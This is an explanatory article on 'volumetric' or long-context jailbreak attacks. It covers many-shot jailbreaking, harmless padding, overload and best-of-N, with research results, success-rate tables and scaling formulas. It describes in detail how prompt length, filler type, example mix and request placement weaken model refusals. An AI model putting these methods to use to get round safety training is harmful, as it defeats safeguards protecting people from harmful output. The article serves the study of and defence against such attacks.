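# Volumetric jailbreak attacks on language models

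## What is a volumetric jailbreak attack?

A volumetric jailbreak attack is an attempt to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse by giving it a very large amount of text along with the request. The text may be hundreds of sample conversations or long stretches of ordinary, harmless prose. The model usually refuses the same request when it appears alone or with only a little text around it. The name comes from Failure-First, a small independent project that studies how AI systems fail under attack. Other researchers mostly use the term "long-context attacks" or name the particular technique.

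### Tokens, refusals and success rates

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the user's latest question. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a public summary of its research on one of these attacks, a window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Hundreds of sample conversations would not have fitted into the earlier window, so this kind of attack became possible only fairly recently.

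Before safety training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this step alignment and describes it as fine-tuning that prevents inappropriate responses. The model learns from many examples of dangerous requests followed by refusals, and it then usually refuses similar requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce harmful content despite this training.

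Many providers (the companies that train or serve a model) also use separate models, called classifiers, to screen inputs or outputs for harmful content. A test on a commercial service then measures the model and its classifiers together. For this reason, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) excludes most commercial models and mainly tests models whose weights anyone can download.

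Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. A strict rate counts only full compliance, while a broad rate also counts partial compliance. If a model complies fully in one attempt out of twenty and partly in two more, the strict rate is 5% and the broad rate is 15%. The broad rates in Failure-First's *Report #181*, 0 to 11.1% across four providers, made volumetric attacks look weak.

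Some studies measure success differently. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both a non-refusal rate, the share of replies without a stock phrase of refusal, and a success rate, the share that a classifier confirmed as fulfilling the harmful goal. On the open model Mistral-7B, longer prompts raised the non-refusal rate but lowered the success rate from 58% to 54.5%, as the model also got worse at the task. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) reports a "compliance rate" that includes every reply its judge did not classify as a refusal. The same percentage in two studies can therefore represent quite different amounts of usable harmful output.

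### Where the label comes from

Adrian Wedd runs Failure-First from Cygnet, Tasmania. Except for Wedd, the more than a dozen specialists listed by name and portfolio on its team page are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each working to a standing brief. Wedd sets the direction, reviews the findings and takes responsibility for what the project publishes. The project also sells red-team assessments and safety audits. It publishes its reports on its own website, and the ones behind the volumetric label have not been peer reviewed.

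Failure-First's *Attack Technique Evolution Timeline* groups 81 jailbreak techniques into five broad families: personas, encodings, volumetric attacks, multi-turn attacks and exploits of a model's visible reasoning. Its whole entry for the volumetric family is "Many-shot, long-context saturation", which names two techniques but doesn't specify how many examples or tokens make an attack volumetric. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether Failure-First's own many-shot test on two small models qualifies. That test used only 8 examples because longer prompts would not fit, whereas Anthropic had used up to 256.

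The name varies between documents. *Report #181* describes the family as "overwhelming-context attacks", while a Failure-First dataset page calls the many-shot technique "Context Flooding". Failure-First's *Attack Pattern Taxonomy* has four top-level classes (recursive, substitution, framing and temporal), none of which is volumetric. It seems fairest to treat the label as a working category in one project's database, without settled boundaries.

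"Volumetric" also has an older meaning in network security, where it describes a denial-of-service attack in which many machines send traffic to a website at once, until the connection is full and ordinary visitors cannot get through. Both kinds of attack rely on bulk, and in both the individual pieces can look harmless. But a flooded connection drops traffic because it has run out of bandwidth, and a model given a long prompt has not run out of anything comparable. If the prompt fits in the context window, the model processes it and replies. If it is too long, the service typically cuts it short or returns an error, and the attacker gains nothing. The aims are also opposite, since a flood is meant to stop the website from answering and a jailbreak is meant to get an answer from the model. Failure-First describes the mechanism as "Saturation of the attention mechanism", which suggests that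 some capacity fills up, but the phrase is a metaphor until someone identifies and measures that capacity.

### Which attacks belong to the family

Many-shot jailbreaking is the clearest example of a volumetric jailbreak attack. The attacker writes a long series of invented dialogues, called "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and then adds the real request. The peer-reviewed paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) calls this "a family of simple long-context attacks". The model still refuses after a handful of dialogues, but harmful answers become more likely as the number grows, and the increase follows a regular curve. Anthropic's researchers connect this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining.

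Long-context saturation surrounds the request with very long text, which may be harmless. Shah and colleagues had a language model write passages on the general subject of each harmful request, without including the answer, and used these as padding. They tested the attack on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, but only from 23% to 29% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shah and colleagues say their attack differs from the many-shot kind because nothing in the padding is harmful, so an input filter has less to detect.

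Whether these are two attacks or one depends on how much the content of the padding matters, and the evidence on that conflicts. Kim and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, ordinary questions and answers, a mixture of both, continuous prose, or dummy Latin text. On Llama models, the ordinary material worked at least as well as the harmful material. They also varied the number of examples within the same length and found that success was more closely related to length than to the number of examples. If that held generally, many-shot jailbreaking would be one more way of filling the context window, and "volumetric" would be an accurate term for it.

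Dai and Patel formally tested a closely related idea, the "total-count hypothesis", which holds that a model learns a general rule of compliance from its examples, whatever they are about. Under this hypothesis, the probability of complying with a harmful request is f(N_b + N_h), where N_b is the number of benign examples, N_h is the number of harmful ones, and f is some function of their sum alone. Replacing benign examples with harmful ones should therefore have no effect if the total stays the same. They tested this with 1,404 harmful queries and totals from 4 to 128 examples, and the results contradicted the hypothesis. On three of four open models, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, complied at a low rate throughout, though the differences between mixes were still statistically detectable at the larger totals.

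Dai and Patel then lengthened the prompt by adding benign examples, keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. Compliance fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, did not change significantly on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B, and rose very slightly on GPT-OSS-20B.

Both groups used Llama 3.1 models, so the choice of models alone does not explain their disagreement, but differences in set-up could. When Kim and colleagues compared types of content, they used an opening instruction that itself pushed the model towards misbehaviour. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. Their results may therefore show that long padding weakens a model's resistance to a bad instruction, which is a different effect from learning by example. They also used only 50 test queries, far fewer than Dai and Patel. For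 many-shot prompts alone, Dai and Patel's experiment is probably the better guide, and it supports treating the two members of the family as distinct.

In its timeline, Failure-First describes many-shot attacks as giving a model "hundreds of benign examples". This looks like a slip, since Anil and colleagues used demonstrations of undesirable behaviour, and Failure-First's longer history of jailbreaking correctly describes question-and-answer pairs "demonstrating harmful compliance". Test prompts based on the timeline's description would test a different attack, one that is considerably weaker on some models.

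Overload attacks are a borderline case because they rely on demanding side tasks or convoluted wording rather than quantity, and even a short prompt can contain either. Failure-First's entry does not include them. *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) presents an attack in which the model must solve a decoding puzzle before it reaches the harmful instruction. The puzzle is meant to use up resources the model would need for its safety behaviour. In *InfoFlood* (2025), the request itself is reworded in such tangled language that the model misjudges its intent.

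Overload attacks fit better as relatives of volumetric attacks than as a type of them, because a category that included every confusing prompt would no longer have much to do with volume. They are useful for testing whether workload has an effect of its own. There is still a case for including them. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (2024) treats irrelevant tasks as units of load and measures the load by the number of tokens the model writes in response, which is a measure of output volume. The paper adds that a many-shot prompt raises cognitive load too, which would make many-shot jailbreaking a special case of overload. The terms also overlap in ordinary use. The history by Failure-First describes "cognitive overload techniques" that bury requests in "walls of benign context", which is another name for long-context saturation.

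### What falls outside it

A multi-turn attack escalates over several exchanges. The best-known example, Crescendo, starts with innocuous questions and moves step by step towards the harmful one. The model's own earlier replies help lead it to comply. In a many-shot attack, the attacker supplies every line in advance, including the assistant's, even when the examples are formatted as earlier turns in a conversation, as in Dai and Patel's experiments.

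Failure-First blurs this distinction in its timeline, which calls 2024 the "Volumetric" era, puts both many-shot and multi-turn attacks in it, and lists Crescendo as a landmark. The list of families on the same page keeps multi-turn attacks separate. In *Report #181*, which also separates them, multi-turn attacks succeeded in 40% to 82% of attempts, depending on the provider, compared with 0 to 11.1% for volumetric attacks. If the project had pooled them, it might well not have found that volumetric attacks rarely work. In a 2026 evaluation of 15 proprietary models by the networking company Cisco, single-turn and multi-turn attacks produced different rankings of which models were safest, which is another reason to keep multi-turn results separate. The attack in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) has a similar name but differs from both many-shot and multi-turn attacks. It is a conversation in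 which each turn asks a different question with a different target.

Volume can also come from the number of attempts, in which case each input can be short. In this method, usually called best-of-N, the attacker sends N altered versions of a request and needs only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why best-of-N and per-attempt success rates should not go in the same column. An attacker can also combine best-of-N with longer prompts. Shah and colleagues treat the two as competing uses of a fixed computing budget, and found that with a larger budget, lengthening the prompt works better than adding more attempts.

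A denial-of-service attack on a language model is volumetric in the network-security sense. The attacker sends enormous or compute-intensive inputs to slow the service down or run up its owner's bill. These inputs may look much like those of a volumetric jailbreak, but the attack can succeed without the model producing anything its developer trained it to refuse.

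## How does many-shot jailbreaking work?

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a language model's tendency to continue patterns in its prompt. The attacker fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which harmful questions get helpful answers, then adds another harmful question. Safety training makes a refusal likely, but the model follows the pattern more often as the number of sample dialogues grows.

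The attack needs enough room in the context window and, in its basic form, a developer interface that accepts an invented conversation history. Anthropic's researchers noted that consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not accept one. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights or to search for an unusual string of characters.

### The 2024 experiments

Other researchers had already tried the attack with a few examples, under names such as "few-shot hacking" and "in-context attack". Anil and colleagues, from Anthropic and other institutions, studied what happens as the number of examples grows into the hundreds. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023.

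For their main test, the team had a model write about 10,000 malicious questions that break the usage policies of large AI companies, and checked a sample by hand. Another copy of Claude 2.0, given about a dozen labelled examples, classified each reply as a refusal or potentially harmful. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 replies that people had also labelled. The table gives the share of harmful replies in four categories.

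| Sample dialogues | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The paper gives no error bars, but every percentage in its results is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 questions per cell. With that many questions, chance would move a figure by at most about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise down each column. However, the judge is wrong about 2% of the time, so rates like the 0.4% and 1.2% in the top two rows could be entirely due to its mistakes.

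The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team did not see the rate of harmful replies level off. The continued rise is clearer in some categories than in others. In the discriminatory category, increasing the number of dialogues from 128 to 205 produced only about eight more harmful replies out of 256.

Two other tests produced higher rates. One used 568 harmless questions and counted how often Claude 2.0 insulted the person asking. It did so in half its replies after about 8 examples and in more than 90% after 256. The other test asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, after examples in which the assistant always gave the malevolent answer. With more than 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave that answer almost every time. The paper's general claim that the attack "works consistently with 256 shots" fits these tests better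 than the malicious requests, since Claude 2.0 still resisted most of the violent or hateful requests at 205 dialogues.

The team compared models using only the yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 all came close to 100% on psychopathy with enough examples, although Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited the number of examples. The team left out Google's models because it could not get the probabilities it needed from them. The evidence that the attack works on different companies' models therefore consists of one-word answers, which are very different from working instructions for a crime.

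Part of the team repeated the work with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests when the prompt included 128 examples. The best other attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0 reached 2%. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

Newer models have replaced all five models in the study, so its percentages are out of date. Its account of how success grows with the number of examples has held up better.

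### The power law

Success rates are imprecise when an attack rarely works. If 256 attempts produce no harmful reply, the true rate could be zero or about 1%. The team therefore also measured probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A researcher can use this to calculate how likely the model was to produce a harmful answer written in advance, even if no attempt produces it.

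On all their tests, Anthropic's researchers found that this quantity followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots, the sample dialogues in the prompt.
- P is the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer, and E means the average over many questions.
- The left-hand side as a whole is the negative log-likelihood. It is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely.
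- C sets the height of the curve. When K is 0, C is the negative log-likelihood after a single shot.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the curve falls as shots accumulate.
- K is a floor that remains however many shots the attacker adds.

If K is 0, the negative log-likelihood is C·n^(−α), which appears as a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. If K is positive, the line gradually flattens as n grows.

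An example with invented constants (C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0) shows what this means for an attacker. It assumes that every question behaves alike. The last column gives the chance that a tester sees no success in 20 independent attempts.

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer | Chance of 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 18% |
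| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% | practically nil |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer. The probability of that answer changes much less evenly, because it depends exponentially on the negative log-likelihood. A tester who stopped at 4 shots would most likely record a success rate of 0% and might call the model resistant, even though it would give the harmful answer more than half the time at 256 shots.

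A test with few shots can show almost nothing about a model's vulnerability to many-shot jailbreaking. The attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 rose from about 1% or less with 8 dialogues to between 39% and 73% with 205. Failure-First tested two small models with 8 examples, so a low success rate would be expected whether or not they were vulnerable to longer prompts.

The true curve may be even less informative for small numbers of shots. In that range, the team got a closer fit from a "bounded" power law, which replaces n with (1 + n/n_c). The constant n_c marks roughly where the steep part of the curve begins, and below it additional examples change very little.

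The power law shows that more examples push the model toward harmful answers and how that push grows, but it does not give the percentage of attacks that will succeed. P is the probability of one exact answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is close to the rate at which the model gives the harmful reply, but the answer to a malicious request can be several paragraphs long. On those requests, the negative log-likelihoods were in the hundreds, so the model had almost no chance of producing any particular wording. Claude 2.0 still answered most of them harmfully at 205 dialogues in three of the four categories, because a harmful answer can be worded in very many ways.

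### Do the examples have to match the request?

An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have examples of it to put in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers tested whether this lack of examples protects the model. They took deception as the target and drew the examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

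Deception was a favourable case. When the team repeated the mixed version with each category as the target, the mismatch between examples and target lowered success for most categories, though success still rose with the number of examples. In the HarmBench experiment, examples from the same category as the request helped somewhat, mainly when there were few examples.

These results suggest that the model picks up something broader than a topic, perhaps a general habit of answering whatever the user asks. A narrow set of examples would not establish that habit, because the model could just as well infer that it should answer only one kind of question. The researchers suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak for any request. They did not build one, and the losses in most categories are some evidence against the idea. Later experiments gave conflicting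 results on whether the examples need to be harmful at all.

### The link to ordinary learning from examples

Many-shot prompts also have legitimate uses. A user who wants a model to sort customer complaints can show it a hundred sorted ones first, and the model will usually do better. If jailbreaking by example is the same process applied to harmful behaviour, adding examples should improve jailbreaks and ordinary tasks in the same way.

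Anthropic's researchers checked this on six ordinary tests, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, using Claude 2.0 before its safety training. Results on all six followed power laws. The team called this some evidence that the mechanisms are related. Their caution seems right, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. But if the mechanisms are the same, a developer cannot remove the one behind the jailbreak without also making the model worse at learning from a user's examples.

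The team also showed how a power law could arise in theory. Suppose the model condenses each example into a list of numbers, averages these lists, and uses the average to decide how to answer. With n examples, the average typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of −1. Real models are far more complicated, and the researchers left it to others to test whether anything like this happens inside them.

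If many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning, models that learn better from examples should also be easier to attack. Anthropic suggested that this might explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and had larger exponents. A small difference in the exponent can greatly change the number of examples needed. With C = 10 and K = 0, as in the invented example, reaching a probability of 50% takes about 208 examples if α is 0.5 but about 86 if α is 0.6.

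The paper's appendix, however, shows that the effect of model size depends on the task. It covers an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On factual questions and school mathematics, a single exponent fitted every size, and larger models differed only in having a lower floor. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. All of this evidence also comes from one company's models. It is not a safe basis for predicting that the newest and largest model will be the easiest to jailbreak, especially as developers also change their safety training from one generation to the next.

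### Rival curves

Later researchers have mostly accepted that more examples help the attacker, but have disagreed about the shape of the curve. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to derive a different formula. They treat a model as a mixture of possible authors, here a harmless assistant and a harmful one. Safety training gives the harmful assistant a very small starting probability, called the prior. The harmful assistant is more likely than the harmless one to produce each harmful example, so each example multiplies the odds in the harmful assistant's favour by a factor r greater than 1. After n examples, the odds are the starting odds multiplied by rⁿ.

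In this account, lowering the prior only delays the attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting odds are one to a million and r is 1.2. The odds become even after about 76 examples. Safety training that made the starting odds a thousand times lower, one to a billion, would raise the number of examples needed only to about 114.

Something like this seems to have happened in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues compared the model before and after instruction tuning (the later training that makes a model follow requests and includes its safety training). The tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but did not stop the model from picking up that behaviour from examples. In the 2024 experiments, further safety training similarly raised the height of the power law but left its exponent largely unchanged.

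The Bayesian formula does not clearly fit the data better than the power law. Arora and colleagues fitted four curves to results from seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning tests, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. The average error ranged from 16.0% of the mean probability for a logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, with the Bayesian formula at 16.3%. Most differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula was better at forecasting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law, but that test used tiny models trained on artificial data. The researchers don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

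Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the two approaches. They kept the Bayesian odds but assumed that each further example adds less evidence than the one before, in line with the power law:

log odds of the harmful answer = b + γ · n^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, which is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The constant α again controls how the effect changes with n, but its value can differ from the α in the earlier formula. The curve is S-shaped, with a fairly sudden switch. With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the harmful answer is about 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81.

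On Llama-3.1-8B, across five sets of yes-or-no personality questions, the formula's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the model's behaviour (r = 0.98). The experiment also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from each trait by varying amounts. The predictions were for amounts left out of the fitting, so the correlation does not measure how well the formula predicts behaviour on long prompts from short ones. Bigelow and colleagues had also chosen traits that models learn within 128 examples, so the switch was bound to appear within that range.

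The S-curve and the simple power law cannot both be exactly right, because with very many examples the negative log-likelihood falls faster under the S-curve than under any power law. The difference is hard to see over the range that researchers have tested. It also hardly matters for a safety tester, because under all the proposed curves a model can look safe with a few examples and fail with many.

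### Success rates on newer models

Newer models still become more vulnerable as examples accumulate. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) covers seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. The attack's success rate rose with the number of harmful examples in all seven. It also rose with the proportion of harmful examples in the prompt, which agrees with Dai and Patel's results for text.

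The size of the increase varies by model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested prompts of 32 to 256 examples. Without any added defence, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 22.0% to 39.5%. At 256 examples, the rate was only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, both much larger models. Within the Claude 2.0 family, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. The comparison does not refute that finding, because these models come from different companies with different safety training, but it shows that other factors can outweigh size.

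Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples and did not go higher at 128 or 256. None of the formulas predicts a peak. One possible reason is that small models handle very long prompts badly. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near the end of their context windows, so they discarded the last 10% of the data. The peak is uncertain because Chen and colleagues also list 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen in a table labelled as 32-shot results, while their text gives those figures for longer prompts. At least one of the labels is wrong.

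If Kim and colleagues are right that length matters more than the number of examples, all of these curves should have length on the horizontal axis instead. Most many-shot experiments cannot separate the two effects, because adding examples also adds length.

The definition of success may matter as much as either quantity. In the 2024 study, Mistral 7B gave the psychopathic reply to nearly every yes-or-no question once the prompt was long enough. When Shah and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for their own attack, it succeeded on only 12.5% of harmful requests on Mistral. The prompts differed too, but a model can say "yes" to a disturbing statement far more easily than it can write usable harmful instructions.

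## Can length or workload alone weaken refusals?

Length alone can weaken refusals in some language models, but the effect is unreliable, and some models refuse more often as the prompt grows. Making a harmful request harder to recognise has a larger and more consistent effect, even in a short prompt.

### Filling the context window with different material

Kim and colleagues tested eight open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each test prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests that models refused when given nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies.

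In one set of tests, the prompt began with a plain instruction to be a helpful chatbot, followed by harmful examples of about 250 tokens each. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

| Model | No examples | 128 examples (about 32,000 tokens) | 256 examples (about 64,000) | 512 examples (about 128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.6% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 22% |
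| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 6% | 4% | 78% |

Almost all of the increase came in the final doubling of prompt length, close to the maximum these models accept. At that length, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B complied with most requests, while three of the other four models complied with almost none. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the largest Llama model complied with most requests but the largest Qwen model did not.

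Some of the jump may come from how the replies were judged. The judge, GPT-4o, had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and to treat acceptance as a likely sign of harm. A garbled reply that neither refuses nor helps could therefore count as a success. Such replies are more likely near the end of a context window, where models often deteriorate. Kim and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy at 96%, but on question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, not on replies to very long prompts.

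To compare different kinds of filler, they replaced the plain instruction with a role-play in which the model's restrictions supposedly no longer applied. Without filler, this worked on about 3% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B. The next table shows the success rate on the same model with filler.

| Filler | About 8,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 2% | 4% | 85% |
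| Ordinary questions and answers | 45% | 0% | 33% |
| An equal mix of the two | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| One ordinary example, repeated | 68% | 21% | 85% |
| Essays | 91% | 17% | 15% |
| Dummy Latin text | 56% | 29% | 95% |

Even meaningless text made this model far more likely to comply, so the filler's content cannot be the whole explanation. But success did not rise steadily with length for any of the fillers. Kim and colleagues describe three phases: an early point where the model is vulnerable, a long stretch in which the attack becomes less effective, and a rebound near the maximum length. The essays showed no rebound. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, dummy text raised success to 42% at about 16,000 tokens, but no filler exceeded about 5% at full length.

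The table also shows that the finding that ordinary material works at least as well as harmful material on Llama models does not hold at every length. It held for Llama-3.1-70B at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the harmful examples worked much better. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain these gaps.

Extra text can also make a working attack fail. In another test, a prompt that opened with a well-known jailbreak text succeeded on 93% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B when two harmful examples followed that text, on 44% with eight examples, and on none with 16 or more.

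The same model assigned more and more probability to a prewritten harmful answer as the number of examples grew, consistent with the power law, but the attack's success rate stayed near zero over most of that range.

Kim and colleagues concluded that length matters more than the number of examples. Their results at full length support this. On Llama-3.1-70B, attacks succeeded on 88% of requests with 128 long examples, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. At about 8,000 tokens, however, the number of examples, or at least their size, made a large difference. Attacks succeeded on 6% of requests with 8 long examples, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones.

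They also compared six topics for the harmful examples and found that none was consistently better across models. Topic did matter on Llama-3.1-70B, where, at full length, examples about discrimination succeeded on 43% of requests and examples about crime succeeded on all of them. They saw no clear benefit from mixing topics, although the Anthropic team had found in 2024 that variety helped. They suggest the difference might be due to the source of their examples, which came mostly from public datasets that models may already have seen.

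In one comparison, safety training appeared to change which filler is dangerous. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B became more vulnerable after harmful examples and stayed robust after harmless ones, as expected if it was learning from the examples. After tuning, it was more resistant to the harmful examples but more vulnerable to the harmless ones.

The only commercial model in the study was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lets users switch off its safety filters. Long filler was mostly a poor attack on this model. Adding essays raised the success rate from 16% to a peak of 49% in a short prompt, but the rate fell below 1% in the longest prompt tested. Repeating a single harmful example 512 times also lowered the rate to below 1%, from 14% with no examples. Varied harmful examples worked better, with a 31% success rate at full length.

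These results show that bulk can change how a model responds to a harmful request. The direction of the effect depends on the model, the filler and the exact length, so the results don't support a general rule that longer prompts are more dangerous.

### Harmless padding about the same subject

Shah and colleagues used their harmless padding without a role-play. They also tried many-shot jailbreaking on the same 80 requests, and the table compares the success rates.

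| Model | Request alone | Harmless padding | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Padding made Llama and Qwen clearly more vulnerable. Gemini largely resisted it, complying with about five more requests out of 80, a difference that could easily be chance. Mistral did not become more vulnerable, but it can't be called resistant because it already complied with more than half of the requests when they appeared alone.

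In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, padding requests to Llama-3.1-8B with unrelated web-page code had much less effect than padding them with text on the same subject as the request. Shah and colleagues describe context length as a main cause of the loss of safety, but this result counts against length alone being enough, since both kinds of padding should then have worked about equally well. The related text resembled textbook or encyclopedia entries, so it may also have made the request look like part of a lesson.

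In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came at the beginning, before the padding. On Llama, both the success rate and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen, putting the request in the middle produced the fewest refusals but also the fewest harmful answers, probably because the model often missed the request. Several kinds of attack on a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o also worked better when the harmful goal was at the start of the agent's prompt.

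Shah and colleagues therefore recommended that applications put the user's request at the end, after long documents. This is easy to do and probably helps where the application assembles the prompt itself, as when a user uploads a report and types a question about it in a separate box. It helps less when the attacker can type everything into one message, because the attacker then chooses the order. It is also not a complete defence, since Kim and colleagues put the request at the end of all their prompts, and some of those prompts still succeeded on most requests.

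### Newer models and plainly stated requests

The models in both of these studies are old by 2026 standards. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly studied harmful requests split into pieces, but as a control they also inserted each of 100 harmful requests word for word into a long text and then asked a neutral question about the information in that text.

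The control is a fairly direct test of length. With no surrounding text, every model handled all 100 requests safely. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, the models handled an average of 95% safely. Eleven of the 15 models scored between 96% and 100%, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91% or 92%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55%, and without it the average would have been about 97%.

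Gemini 2.0 Flash withstood harmless padding best in the tests by Shah and colleagues, but Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest model here. A model family can therefore lose its resistance between generations, or resist only one kind of long prompt.

The other models' high scores are good evidence that length alone does not usually defeat refusals, but they may somewhat overstate how well those models resist. The requests came from AdvBench, a widely used 2023 test set of blunt requests that developers have had years to prepare for. The texts also stopped at 64,000 tokens, and in the study by Kim and colleagues the sharpest increases came after that point.

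### Refusals in long agent sessions

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search or a code editor. Its context window fills with earlier actions and results even when nobody is attacking it. If length alone weakened refusals, an agent would become less safe by working for a long time.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud or disinformation. They used the easiest version of each task and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They also gave the agents harmless tasks to see whether any change was specific to safety.

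The four models behaved in different ways when the padding was random:

- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% of harmful tasks without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. The abstract of the paper gives the final rate as about 10%, while the results section says it was half the original rate, which would be about 40%.
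- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often as it approached its maximum length.
- **GPT-5** refused at a very high rate throughout.

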